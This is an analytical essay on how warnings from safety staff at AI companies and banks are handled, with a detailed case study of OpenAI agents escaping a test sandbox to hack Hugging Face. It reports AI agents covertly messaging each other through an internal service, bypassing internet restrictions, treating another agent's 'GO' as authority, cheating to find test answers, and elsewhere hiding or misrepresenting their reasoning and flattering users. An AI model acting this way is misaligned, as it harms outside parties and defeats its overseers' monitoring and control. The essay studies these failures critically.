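Its other results complicate the case for giving safety staff a direct line to the board. Having the risk officer among a bank's top executives made no significant difference. Banks with a risk committee had worse returns unless the committee met often. According to the estimates, a bank whose committee met four times a year did about 12 points worse than a bank with no committee, and the committee had to meet more than six times a year for the bank to do as well. A committee that rarely meets may reassure everyone without checking much, but banks might also have created committees because they were already in trouble.

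Boards were not always cautious. Banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and did worse in some comparisons. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to maximise returns for shareholders, who welcomed the risks at the time. If so, reporting to the board helps only when its members are willing to hear about risks.

Both bank studies mainly measure losses to shareholders. A board that listens to warnings about the share price may be much less attentive to dangers to people who own no shares.

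### More internal reports, fewer lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied records from a company that runs such systems for other firms. They found that firms whose employees made more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. This gives executives reason to doubt that a quiet whistleblowing hotline is good news.

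The number of reports a firm receives depends on how many problems it has and on how willing its staff are to report them. A firm with 100 problems whose staff report a tenth of them will receive 10 reports. A firm with 40 problems whose staff report half of them will receive 20, even though it is in better condition. It will also know more about its own faults.

The finding does not prove that reports prevent lawsuits. Well-run firms may receive more reports because their employees trust them, and may avoid lawsuits for other reasons. But the result is a good argument against rewarding managers for having few complaints.

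### What a study of AI companies would need

There seems to be no comparable dataset for AI companies. The injury studies were possible because US law requires employers to log injuries that need more than first aid, and the bank studies were possible because listed companies must publish facts about their boards and senior pay. Neither kind of record shows how often an AI company's safety staff object to a launch, or what happens when they do. A useful dataset would contain at least the following.

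| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Every launch, including uneventful ones | To compare harm with and without an overruled objection |
| Each objection in its author's own words, before the launch | So that hindsight cannot alter it |
| Who decided, what they had read and their reasons | To distinguish an overruled concern from one that nobody considered |
| The time and staff the safety team requested and received | To detect overruling by lack of resources |
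| Whom the head of safety reports to, and whether they can stop a launch | To test whether their standing matters |
| Harm within a fixed period, defined the same way at every company | To avoid counting only the cases that reach the news |

There are too few leading AI companies to repeat the bank studies, so researchers would have to compare launches rather than companies. If a serious incident followed 2 per cent of ordinary launches and 4 per cent of launches that went ahead over an objection, a study would need about 1,100 launches of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

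Counting minor incidents would help, just as injury researchers learn more from sprains and cuts than from explosions. But researchers would have to assume, as Hausman did for reactors, that a company with fewer small failures is also less likely to have a catastrophic one. That assumption may be weaker for AI, because a new model can have dangerous abilities that earlier models lacked.

Companies would also have to keep the records the same way. If each chose what to disclose, the one that logged objections most honestly could appear to have the most trouble, and its rivals would have a reason to record less.

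## The record at AI companies: interviews, resignations and published accounts

There is no full record of objections at AI companies, so the evidence comes from interviews, resignation statements, leaks and the companies' own statements. The interviews are mostly about "responsible AI", the work of keeping AI products fair, private, safe and understandable. Many took place before today's leading AI companies became large, so they describe technology firms in general.

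### What people who raise concerns describe

In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations, and published the findings in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Eleven did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 did it alone. One said that new topics ran into the question "Whose job is this?" Most said their employers acted only under outside pressure, and some got their way in meetings by asking what would happen if investigative reporters found out.

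The researchers then presented their early results at a workshop, where several groups recommended giving people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, a veto over AI systems that nobody could override. Sah and Stiglitz's model implies that a veto shared this widely would also stop many good products, so a company would probably have to limit who could use it and for what.

A few years later, many technology companies had hired AI ethics specialists. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff, for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). They found that product teams were usually friendly but often did nothing. Product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders set launch dates to please investors. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team in "getting in the way of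 somebody's product launch".

Ethics staff also struggled to meet the standard of proof. One intern had to show that slowing down harmful activity would lose a platform less money than leaving it alone, and he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. He also had three managers in three months. Staff with little authority had to rely on personal relationships to get anything changed, so each reorganisation could undo much of their work.

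As a result, according to Ali and colleagues, individuals carry the risk. One man left the company where he had started the ethics work because he expected to be the one who spotted a serious problem just before a launch, with no protection if he spoke up. This is the reverse of diffusion of responsibility, because one person feels the whole duty to act while everyone else can assume the ethics team is handling it.

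Ali and colleagues call the gap between policy and practice "decoupling", but they don't think the ethics jobs were merely for show. Ethics staff did change products, especially when a team consulted them early or when they presented a fairness problem as a quality problem. One staff member made a point of rarely saying "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers.

The study has an obvious gap because many of the more than 150 people the researchers contacted declined, some citing confidentiality agreements. The companies involved had at least about 6,000 employees, far more than OpenAI had at the time.

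### Small concerns and large ones

Software engineers seem to have more success raising narrow ethical concerns than broad ones. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns they had had at work and interviewed 21 of them. When one engineer noticed a fault in a safety simulation for construction cranes, his employer investigated at once and found a data entry error. The same engineer also objected to a feature that rounded off map coordinates and could wrongly deny people insurance, but the client said she didn't care and his manager threatened to fire him. Another engineer, who worked for a payday lender, thought the business itself was wrong but never raised this because it would have amounted to asking the founders to close the company.

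Safety staff at AI companies raise concerns that range from minor to fundamental. Fixing an assistant that forwards a private file helps the company sell the product, but a researcher who doubts that the company should train a more powerful model at all is questioning its main purpose. A good record of fixing faults is therefore weak evidence of how the company would treat the more fundamental objection.

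Money and immigration status also affected who spoke up. Engineers with savings found it easier to refuse work, while those on employer-sponsored visas risked having to leave the country if they lost their jobs. Some respondents found it harder to object to a friendly boss than to a distant one. Respondents chose to take part because they had already had concerns, so Widder and colleagues could not estimate how common such concerns are. In a different survey of 421 developers, reported by IT Brew (2026), over half said they had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company.

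### Newer studies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. More than 120 mention that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Awareness had grown and dedicated jobs had become more common, but staff still reported too little time and too few people, and start-ups did worse than large companies. Upcoming regulation was one of the more effective arguments for getting resources.

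These studies largely agree, but most relied on interviews, typically with a couple of dozen people, and only two ran controlled experiments. They also tended to interview similar people. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that earlier research had concentrated on "champions" of responsible AI, and instead studies employees who run into these issues without wanting to lead on them. Champions know best how often their advice is not followed, but they are less well placed to judge whether it was right.

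Most employees at the companies building the most advanced models must be aware of the dangers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with staff at such companies and with academics. All the company staff interviewed reported regular internal discussions about AI that improves itself. One was impressed that leaders "are aware of these worries and talk openly about them". That is one person's impression, but it helps balance the accounts of people who resigned. It also means that poor communication may not be these companies' main problem, since a leader can discuss a danger openly and still decide to go ahead.

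### Warnings that managers rejected

OpenAI's own account provides the clearest case of a rejected warning. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. It withdrew the update three days later. OpenAI said that its standard tests had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company admitted that launching had been "the wrong call" (FXStreet, 2025).

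OpenAI's testers had not named flattery as the problem with the update, and the company had no pre-launch test that tracked it. ISPR's *Perils of presence* quotes OpenAI's account of having to decide whether to hold back the update "despite positive evaluations and A/B test results". Managers heard a vague objection and gave more weight to those results, so FXStreet's claim that OpenAI ignored its testers is too simple. Morton Thiokol's engineers were similarly unable to put a figure on their concern before the Challenger launch.

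A vague objection can still be worth acting on. If, for example, one update in 20 is seriously flawed, and testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of flawed updates and 20 per cent of good ones, their unease raises the chance of a serious flaw from 5 to about 14 per cent. That is probably too low to justify cancelling the update but high enough to justify another week of testing. OpenAI said afterwards that it would be willing to block a launch because of such impressions, even when the measurements looked good. Its account is unusually firm evidence because the company was describing its own mistake, although it also chose which details to publish.

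A second warning concerned a ChatGPT user. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff had debated, months earlier, whether to tell the police about a user who had described gun violence and later carried out a mass shooting in Canada. Managers decided against it. OpenAI said it had banned the account, but that the messages had not met its threshold for contacting the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

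This decision may have been more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. If 1,000 users a year wrote similar things and one of them went on to kill someone, reporting them all would send the police to 999 people who were no danger to others. A company could reasonably decide that reporting them all was still justified, but it would have to set a general rule, and the staff who wanted to report this user may also have wanted to report others who never harmed anyone. The account of the debate comes from unnamed people, while the company has confirmed the ban and the threshold.

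### Teams without enough time or computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

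Fortune magazine reported that month that the team had never received the promised share, citing about half a dozen people. Leike's complaint is first-hand, but outsiders have not seen the figures, and the promise was loose enough that a breach would be hard to prove. After ten months, OpenAI could have said that most of the computing power was still to come. The promise also covered only the computing power the company had in 2023. If that later grew tenfold, a fifth of the original amount would be 2 per cent of the new total.

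Safety testers can also run short of time. *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, published by AIWI, an advocacy group for whistleblowers at AI companies, describes an April 2025 case in which insiders told reporters that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days. Testers of an earlier model had discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into a six-month testing period. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both accounts can be true, because automation speeds up tests a company already knows how to run but helps less with dangers nobody has thought of yet.

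AIWI also reports that the safety organisation at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two or three people for most of 2025. AIWI relied on public sources, mainly journalism, and did not ask the companies to confirm the information.

Moving safety staff can be harder to interpret than cutting them. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) describes how Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams and defended the decision by saying it had moved individual ethics staff into product teams. Staff in a product team hear about problems earlier, which Ali and colleagues' interviewees found very helpful. But the manager whose launch these staff want to delay may then control their time and promotion.

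### Reviews that never reached the product

A manager may bypass a safety team without meaning to. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. The people likely to object had therefore never seen his products, and he had no objections to overrule. He said that each product team had its own standards and that problems "rarely surface" because the company was well managed, but academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

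A test is also less informative if it is run on a different version of the model from the one released. The insiders who complained about OpenAI's shorter tests said the company had run some of them on earlier versions of its models. OpenAI replied that the versions were basically identical. Outsiders can't easily judge this, but the GPT-4o update is a reason to be cautious, since a fairly small change to that model noticeably altered how it responded to users.

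No known objection was overruled or bypassed in the case of Meta's chatbot rules, though they are sometimes described as the same kind of safety failure. In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal document of about 200 pages that allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to AIWI, the company's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages allowing this were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and removed them. The attorneys general of 44 US states then wrote to AI companies about the issue.

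There is strong evidence that several departments approved the rules, but it does not show what each of them read. Each may have checked for its own kind of problem and relied on the others for the rest, as the release committee did in the invented company. Or someone may have read the passage and thought it acceptable. In either case, the chief ethicist's signature on the document did not protect the children who used the chatbots.

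### Changing the rule

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out which safeguards its models need. The new version removed a promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were in place. The company argued that if it stopped alone while less careful rivals carried on, the world could end up less safe.

Events around the same time gave this argument some support. The US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to remove limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Anthropic refused. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the department cut its use of Anthropic's model Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns,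 but critics thought its agreement allowed a wide range of military uses.

Anthropic's two decisions are hard to reconcile. It gave up one limit on the grounds that someone else would go ahead anyway, but kept another even though a rival was ready to take the work. The difference may be that a company that refuses a contract loses one customer, while a company that stops training could lose its place among the leading companies.

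Changing a rule overrules a safety team only if the team wanted to keep the old one, and outsiders can't tell from the published policy whether it did. Some safety staff may have preferred a promise the company could keep to one it would probably break under pressure. The timing is still a reason for suspicion, because the promise was most likely to become a burden just as models became more capable.

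### Speaking together

An employee who objects alone is easier to replace than a large group. One of the engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed thought management might give way if it seemed likely to lose "a big chunk of employees". In July 2026, a much larger group of employees at the leading AI companies made a joint statement, although it was not an ultimatum.

The statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. It had more than 1,200 signatures the day after publication (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison (2026) later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories included senior people such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI development and that it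 hoped to contribute to the work (statement reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

The letter asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown, and some of the people who signed it could overrule a safety team. It was therefore not a revolt of safety staff against their managers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by not cooperating, although all would gain if everyone cooperated. An executive in that position may agree with a warning and still overrule it. A veto inside one company would stop that executive but would not stop rival companies.

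Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, was more critical when he resigned in September 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". In his view, OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were locked in a race because they trusted no rival to be as careful. His experience at both companies gives his account some weight, but he was describing attitudes, and colleagues may have seen them differently.

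By November, some employees were worried about unreleased models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or given a misleading version of it. Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, some wanted to keep the strongest models inside the company, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

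Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety. This is a prediction and doesn't show that executives had overruled a warning. Two dozen sources is a large number for a news report but a small share of the staff at two big companies, and readers cannot tell how many of them worked on safety. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security.

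Anthropic also replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A public release usually has a date, a review and outside testers, but employees can start using an internal model gradually, so there may be no single decision for a safety team to veto.

### When safety staff prevailed

Cases in which safety concerns held back a launch are harder to find, partly because launches that never happen get little coverage. The best recent example is OpenAI's delay of its Astra model in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company slowed the release because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the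 company then planned a broad release, with the strongest cybersecurity abilities limited at first to trusted testers.

Encouragingly, OpenAI delayed the model because it could not prove the model was safe enough, whereas engineers before the Challenger launch felt they had to prove that launching was dangerous. An agreed threshold, similar to an error budget, seems to have made the difference. Most customers got the model after a few weeks and only the riskiest abilities stayed restricted, a kind of compromise that inquiries seldom find.

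There are some reasons to interpret the Astra delay cautiously. OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time, so the threshold that delayed Astra might not delay the next model. The delay also came soon after a serious incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a source as saying that the incident had changed how AI companies thought about safety, but that effect may fade. It is also unclear from the reports whether the safety team had to argue for the delay or executives wanted it anyway.

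A company may also withhold a model for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2, an unreleased system, was one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). When it withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026, it cited the model's ability to find security flaws, but also said the model was very expensive to run. Whether a company releases a model therefore does not by itself show whether safety concerns prevailed.

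Less famous cases better show how individuals succeed. Widder and colleagues describe an engineer who refused to rush out a hospital software update that could endanger patients, and told a manager to discipline or fire him. Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. A researcher who was worried about surveillance moved a project from identifying faces to checking whether two pictures showed the same person. He persuaded his managers by pointing out that the team was too small to work on identification, which was harder. A contractor resigned over a tracking feature and later heard that the client had cancelled the project.

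Resigning is much less effective when the company can easily hire a replacement. One engineer who turned down a contract regretted it after the company hired someone else, and thought it might have been better to take the job and do it badly. Even when a project ends, it can be hard to tell why. Jack Poulson left Google over a censored search engine it was developing for China, after asking internally for clarification for about a month. AIWI says his public campaign helped end it, but he was not the project's only opponent.

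In most of these successes, the objector had an advantage besides a good argument. OpenAI had a threshold it had set in advance, the researcher had a practical excuse that suited his managers, and the contractor was hard to replace. These cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that safety staff should look for such advantages well before a dispute.

### Who tells the story

People who resign, leak documents or go to court have usually lost an argument. Those who win one have little reason to tell a journalist. This can distort the record enormously, as an invented example shows:

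| | Objections accepted | Objections overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Objections in a year | 80 | 20 |
| Chance that outsiders hear about each one | 1% | 10% |
| Expected number in the public record | 0.8 | 2 |

In this example, managers overrule a fifth of objections, but about 71 per cent of the objections that become public were overruled. If we reversed the second row, so that the company advertised its caution and silenced its critics, only about 2 per cent of public objections would be overruled ones. Without knowing how likely each kind of case is to become public, we cannot infer from the public record how often managers overrule objections.

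Both distortions occur at AI companies. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he left in 2024, which put about $2 million at risk, or 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Many people in his position would have signed. Current employees also have reasons to stay silent. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that most OpenAI staff could lose their jobs at any time, along with large future payouts, and that the company's whistleblowing channels ran through its legal team, which would also defend the company.

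Companies choose which good news to share. OpenAI gave the story of the Astra delay to Axios first, when both it and Anthropic were preparing to go public and wanted to look responsible. That does not make the story false, but a company is less likely to announce that it considered a delay and decided against it.

People also leave for several reasons. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes a wave of departures and public warnings in February 2026, and one person leaving Anthropic did so partly to write poetry. Someone who leaves may sincerely emphasise danger and also be tired or disappointed. Those who stay have mixed motives too, since many own shares in the company.

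Collections of cases have similar problems. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) draws 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers in many industries. Between 57 and 67 per cent of these people suffered retaliation. But as Beri and Baker acknowledge, the lists contain only people who succeeded in reporting something and became well known for it. Such lists would rarely include somebody whose manager quietly fixed the problem or somebody who was too afraid to speak.

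AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, six of which name the whistleblower. It found that all six people had tried internal channels first and that every case led to some change at the company. Cases that have no effect are less likely to become known, so an employee deciding whether to speak up should not expect the same success rate. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five, but these numbers also depend on how closely journalists follow each company and how willing its staff are to talk. Stubben and Welch found that firms with more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits, which is another reason not to rank companies by their number of complaints.

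The kind of source matters more than the number of cases. A company's admission of its own mistake is strong evidence, and so is a document that the company confirms is genuine. A named person's account of events they saw is weaker, and matching accounts from several anonymous people are weaker still. Opinions about what executives care about are much weaker, even when many employees share them. By this standard, we can be confident about how OpenAI released the GPT-4o update and that Meta approved its chatbot rules. We can be fairly confident that Superalignment lacked computing power, but much less sure why it did.

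A survey of current employees would help to fill the gap. AIWI has invited staff at six leading AI companies to answer one anonymously and plans to publish a report. People with concerns will probably be more willing to reply, so the share of respondents who report concerns may be higher than the share among all staff. Asking each person to describe the last objection they saw a colleague make, whatever the outcome, would be more informative because the answers would also include objections that managers accepted.

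## A case in detail: the warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to work separately and without direct access to the internet. Instead, they left messages for each other, got online and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Nobody had told them to do this. They took a limited amount of private data and four private collections of code. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale.

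OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks before the break-in, according to dates in a technical report the company published on 26 August. Much of the report is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it easier to believe, although the company has reasons to present itself well. The report identifies staff only by their roles and does not include their messages to each other from the time.

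### What staff saw, and when

The agents' first message was a note that one of them left in a shared internal service on 12 May, asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, so the service became a message board. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet without permission. The report doesn't say which team noticed, whom it told or whether anyone replied.

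On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced the activity to a test run and recognised that the agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

That advice is easier to understand given that this was a test of hacking ability, in which some suspicious activity is normal. If the on-call staff had seen dozens of similar alerts that proved harmless, stopping the run might have seemed excessive. The report doesn't give the number of earlier alerts, so we can't tell how unusual this one looked.

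The agents kept using the service so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it, and OpenAI opened a security incident. The responders took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and built a replacement. The on-call staff had recognised the message board eight days earlier, but according to the report, the leaders handling the incident did not know that it existed or understand why the agents' messages mattered.

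Replacing the service also cleared the message board, which removed the most visible sign that the agents were working together. OpenAI had kept a copy of the old service's storage, so the messages were still available. The company restarted the tests on 7 July.

The agents were back on the internet within about a day, and had a new message board by the afternoon of 8 July. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July but did not know who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

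OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, and this time the company began stopping the tests. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The announcement presented its findings as preliminary and didn't mention the sightings in May and June, which became public five weeks later with the technical report. The report says that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as the report, says they "should have". That wording is closer to an admission of fault because it implies that staff had enough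 information to act.

### The emails about monitoring

The technical report describes what happened after the agents began to misbehave, while a New York Times article from September 2026 covers earlier warnings. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the Business Standard reprint, says that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

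The newspaper saw the messages, which are documentary evidence of the exchange. The employees also claim that the company added no security measures afterwards, but the only evidence for this is their own account, which they gave anonymously because they did not have permission to talk to the press. An executive who replies that the schedule comes first has considered the warning and rejected it, although the article says that executives ignored the two employees.

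The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives a longer account of the article in *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), which includes OpenAI's response. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He added that it knew it had to improve faster and had already slowed some of its AI development. The reported response does not confirm or dispute what the executives wrote.

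The two employees also said that colleagues had for months raised concerns about testing, and that the company either disregarded them or acted too slowly. According to OpenAI employees, its president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, while Sam Altman was not closely involved. If that is correct, identifiable people were in charge of security, and diffusion of responsibility is a less convincing explanation for why the company did not act on the emails.

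Outside researchers who gave their names had similar experiences. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron reported a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey disparaged the lengths they had gone to but later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. He said his report stalled in the official channel until he contacted Stuckey and a friend at the company, who both responded promptly. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. These reports were unrelated to the tests, but they suggest that knowing the right person worked better than using OpenAI's official channel for warnings.

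Older complaints are harder to connect to the incident. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five anonymous people who said staff had raised security concerns with leaders and the board even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with rivals than about security. They mainly worried that outsiders such as foreign governments could steal OpenAI's secrets, which is a different danger from an AI agent breaking out of a test.

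### Did the emails predict the break-in?

OpenAI's account partly supports the two employees. Before the incident, the company had an automated system that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used this system on much of its other work, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI later calculated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

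But it is uncertain whether the executives' reply contributed to the break-in. They defended the pace of testing by pointing to a release date, but the model that did most of the damage had none, so the emails may have concerned other tests. The executives' attitude could still have affected the whole company, for example if teams learned that asking for more monitoring was pointless, but nobody has published evidence of that.

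Better monitoring might not have been enough either. The alert on 27 June gave staff two weeks' notice, but they let the run continue. An extra alert on 10 July would have helped only if the person who received it had been more willing to stop the test.

Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed that their AI systems had escaped from test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge, according to 凤凰网. The article says that OpenAI had the most known cases of worrying behaviour, including about a dozen in which its systems broke into organisations or tried to. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee who refused to sign OpenAI's non-criticism agreement, blamed OpenAI's poor security and careless training but said that its rivals were not much better. If so, the weakness described in the emails may be industry-wide, and different executives at OpenAI might have made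 the same choice.

### Where nobody decided, and where somebody did

Several different failures preceded the break-in, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

| Event | Evidence | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A team saw the messages in late May, with no known response | OpenAI's report | Diffusion or structural secrecy |
| On-call staff let the run continue on 27 June | OpenAI's report | A mistaken judgement, with no known objection |
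| Leaders did not know about the message board on 5 July | OpenAI's report | Structural secrecy |
| Executives put the release date before the employees' concern | Emails seen by the New York Times | Overruling |
| OpenAI added no security measures after the emails | Two anonymous employees | Overruling |
| Leaders and the board heard security warnings before late 2022 | Five anonymous people, according to Reuters | Possibly overruling |

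The late-May sighting is hard to classify because we don't know what the team did next. If its members assumed the security staff already knew, it was a case of diffusion of responsibility. If they reported it to their own manager and the news went no further, it was a case of structural secrecy. They may also have thought it unimportant, since AI models often cheat in training and OpenAI's researchers were used to finding and fixing such cases.

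The events of 5 July are the clearest example of structural secrecy. The security staff saw a damaged service and repaired it. Explaining why agents with different tasks had begun to cooperate was a job for specialists in model behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour may not "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The repair made sense for an ordinary security fault, but OpenAI then gave the same model another chance to misbehave.

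As at NASA and General Motors, how staff classified the problem probably mattered too. Tracing the June alert to a known test probably made it seem less alarming, although the source of the activity was not the most important thing about it.

The leaders handling the July incident would probably have chosen differently if they had received the full warning. Once OpenAI understood what its agents were doing, it stopped the tests within about a day, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model. But by then another company had been harmed, which made stopping a much easier decision. Better communication would probably not have changed the decision of the executives who received the emails, because they already had the warning and went ahead.

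Some familiar problems also arose among the agents themselves. One agent paused because it reasoned that attacking an outside company might be unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission, although neither had the authority to give it. Some agents declined to take part, but others carried on and the break-in went ahead.

### Pausing when in doubt

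After the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to more of its training and testing. A severe alert now pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule reverses the burden of proof by making uncertainty a reason to pause. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop, and the Challenger launch went ahead for much the same reason.

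How much testing time the company loses under the rule depends on how quickly staff can recognise false alarms. Suppose there are 100 severe alerts a year, two of which are genuine, and responders can clear 90 of the 98 false alarms within half an hour. They would then pause eight harmless runs and the two dangerous ones. If each needless pause lasts a day, the company loses eight days of testing a year, which seems worthwhile to avoid a break-in.

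How well the rule works depends largely on what counts as a false alarm. The responders on 27 June found an explanation for the alert, and a tired engineer might clear the next one because "it's only the hacking test". The rule would work better if responders had to establish that the activity was allowed, not just where it came from. OpenAI also says the rule applies to alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning, whereas the June alert came from a different tool.

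OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if the people it pages don't respond. This is a good remedy for diffusion of responsibility, because the test ends if everyone waits for someone else to act, and a person has to take responsibility for continuing it.

The company promised to clarify who can pause or end a run, who can isolate a system and who can approve a restart, and to have its standing safety committees review the changes. The power over restarts may be the most important of these. Staff halted the agents' activity on 5 July, but the tests resumed two days later, before anyone in charge understood the problem. The report doesn't identify who approved that restart. Safety staff have much less than a veto if a product manager can restart a run the morning after they stop it.

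When OpenAI published these plans in August, some were already in use, but it had only promised the new decision rights. It also didn't say whether responders would be protected if they paused an expensive run and turned out to be wrong. An engineer who expects to be blamed for a delay has a reason to clear an alert quickly.

### Two pauses and a cancelled release

After the break-in, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI said the delays had been costly.

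OpenAI began a second pause on 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that it began hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing its agents' unexpected behaviour on federal websites over the summer. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) instead attributes the pause to an agent that got round the company's internet restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS, the pause covered the training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models, and any use of them with tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

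The second pause is mixed evidence about the reforms. An agent had reached the internet again a month after OpenAI published its plan, and a review found earlier cases that nobody had detected. But the company stopped its most important work in September, whereas there was no known response in late May when staff saw agents reach the internet. That is probably the best sign that its response to warnings had changed. It changed under intense public scrutiny, though, and a company may find it harder to keep pausing once that attention fades.

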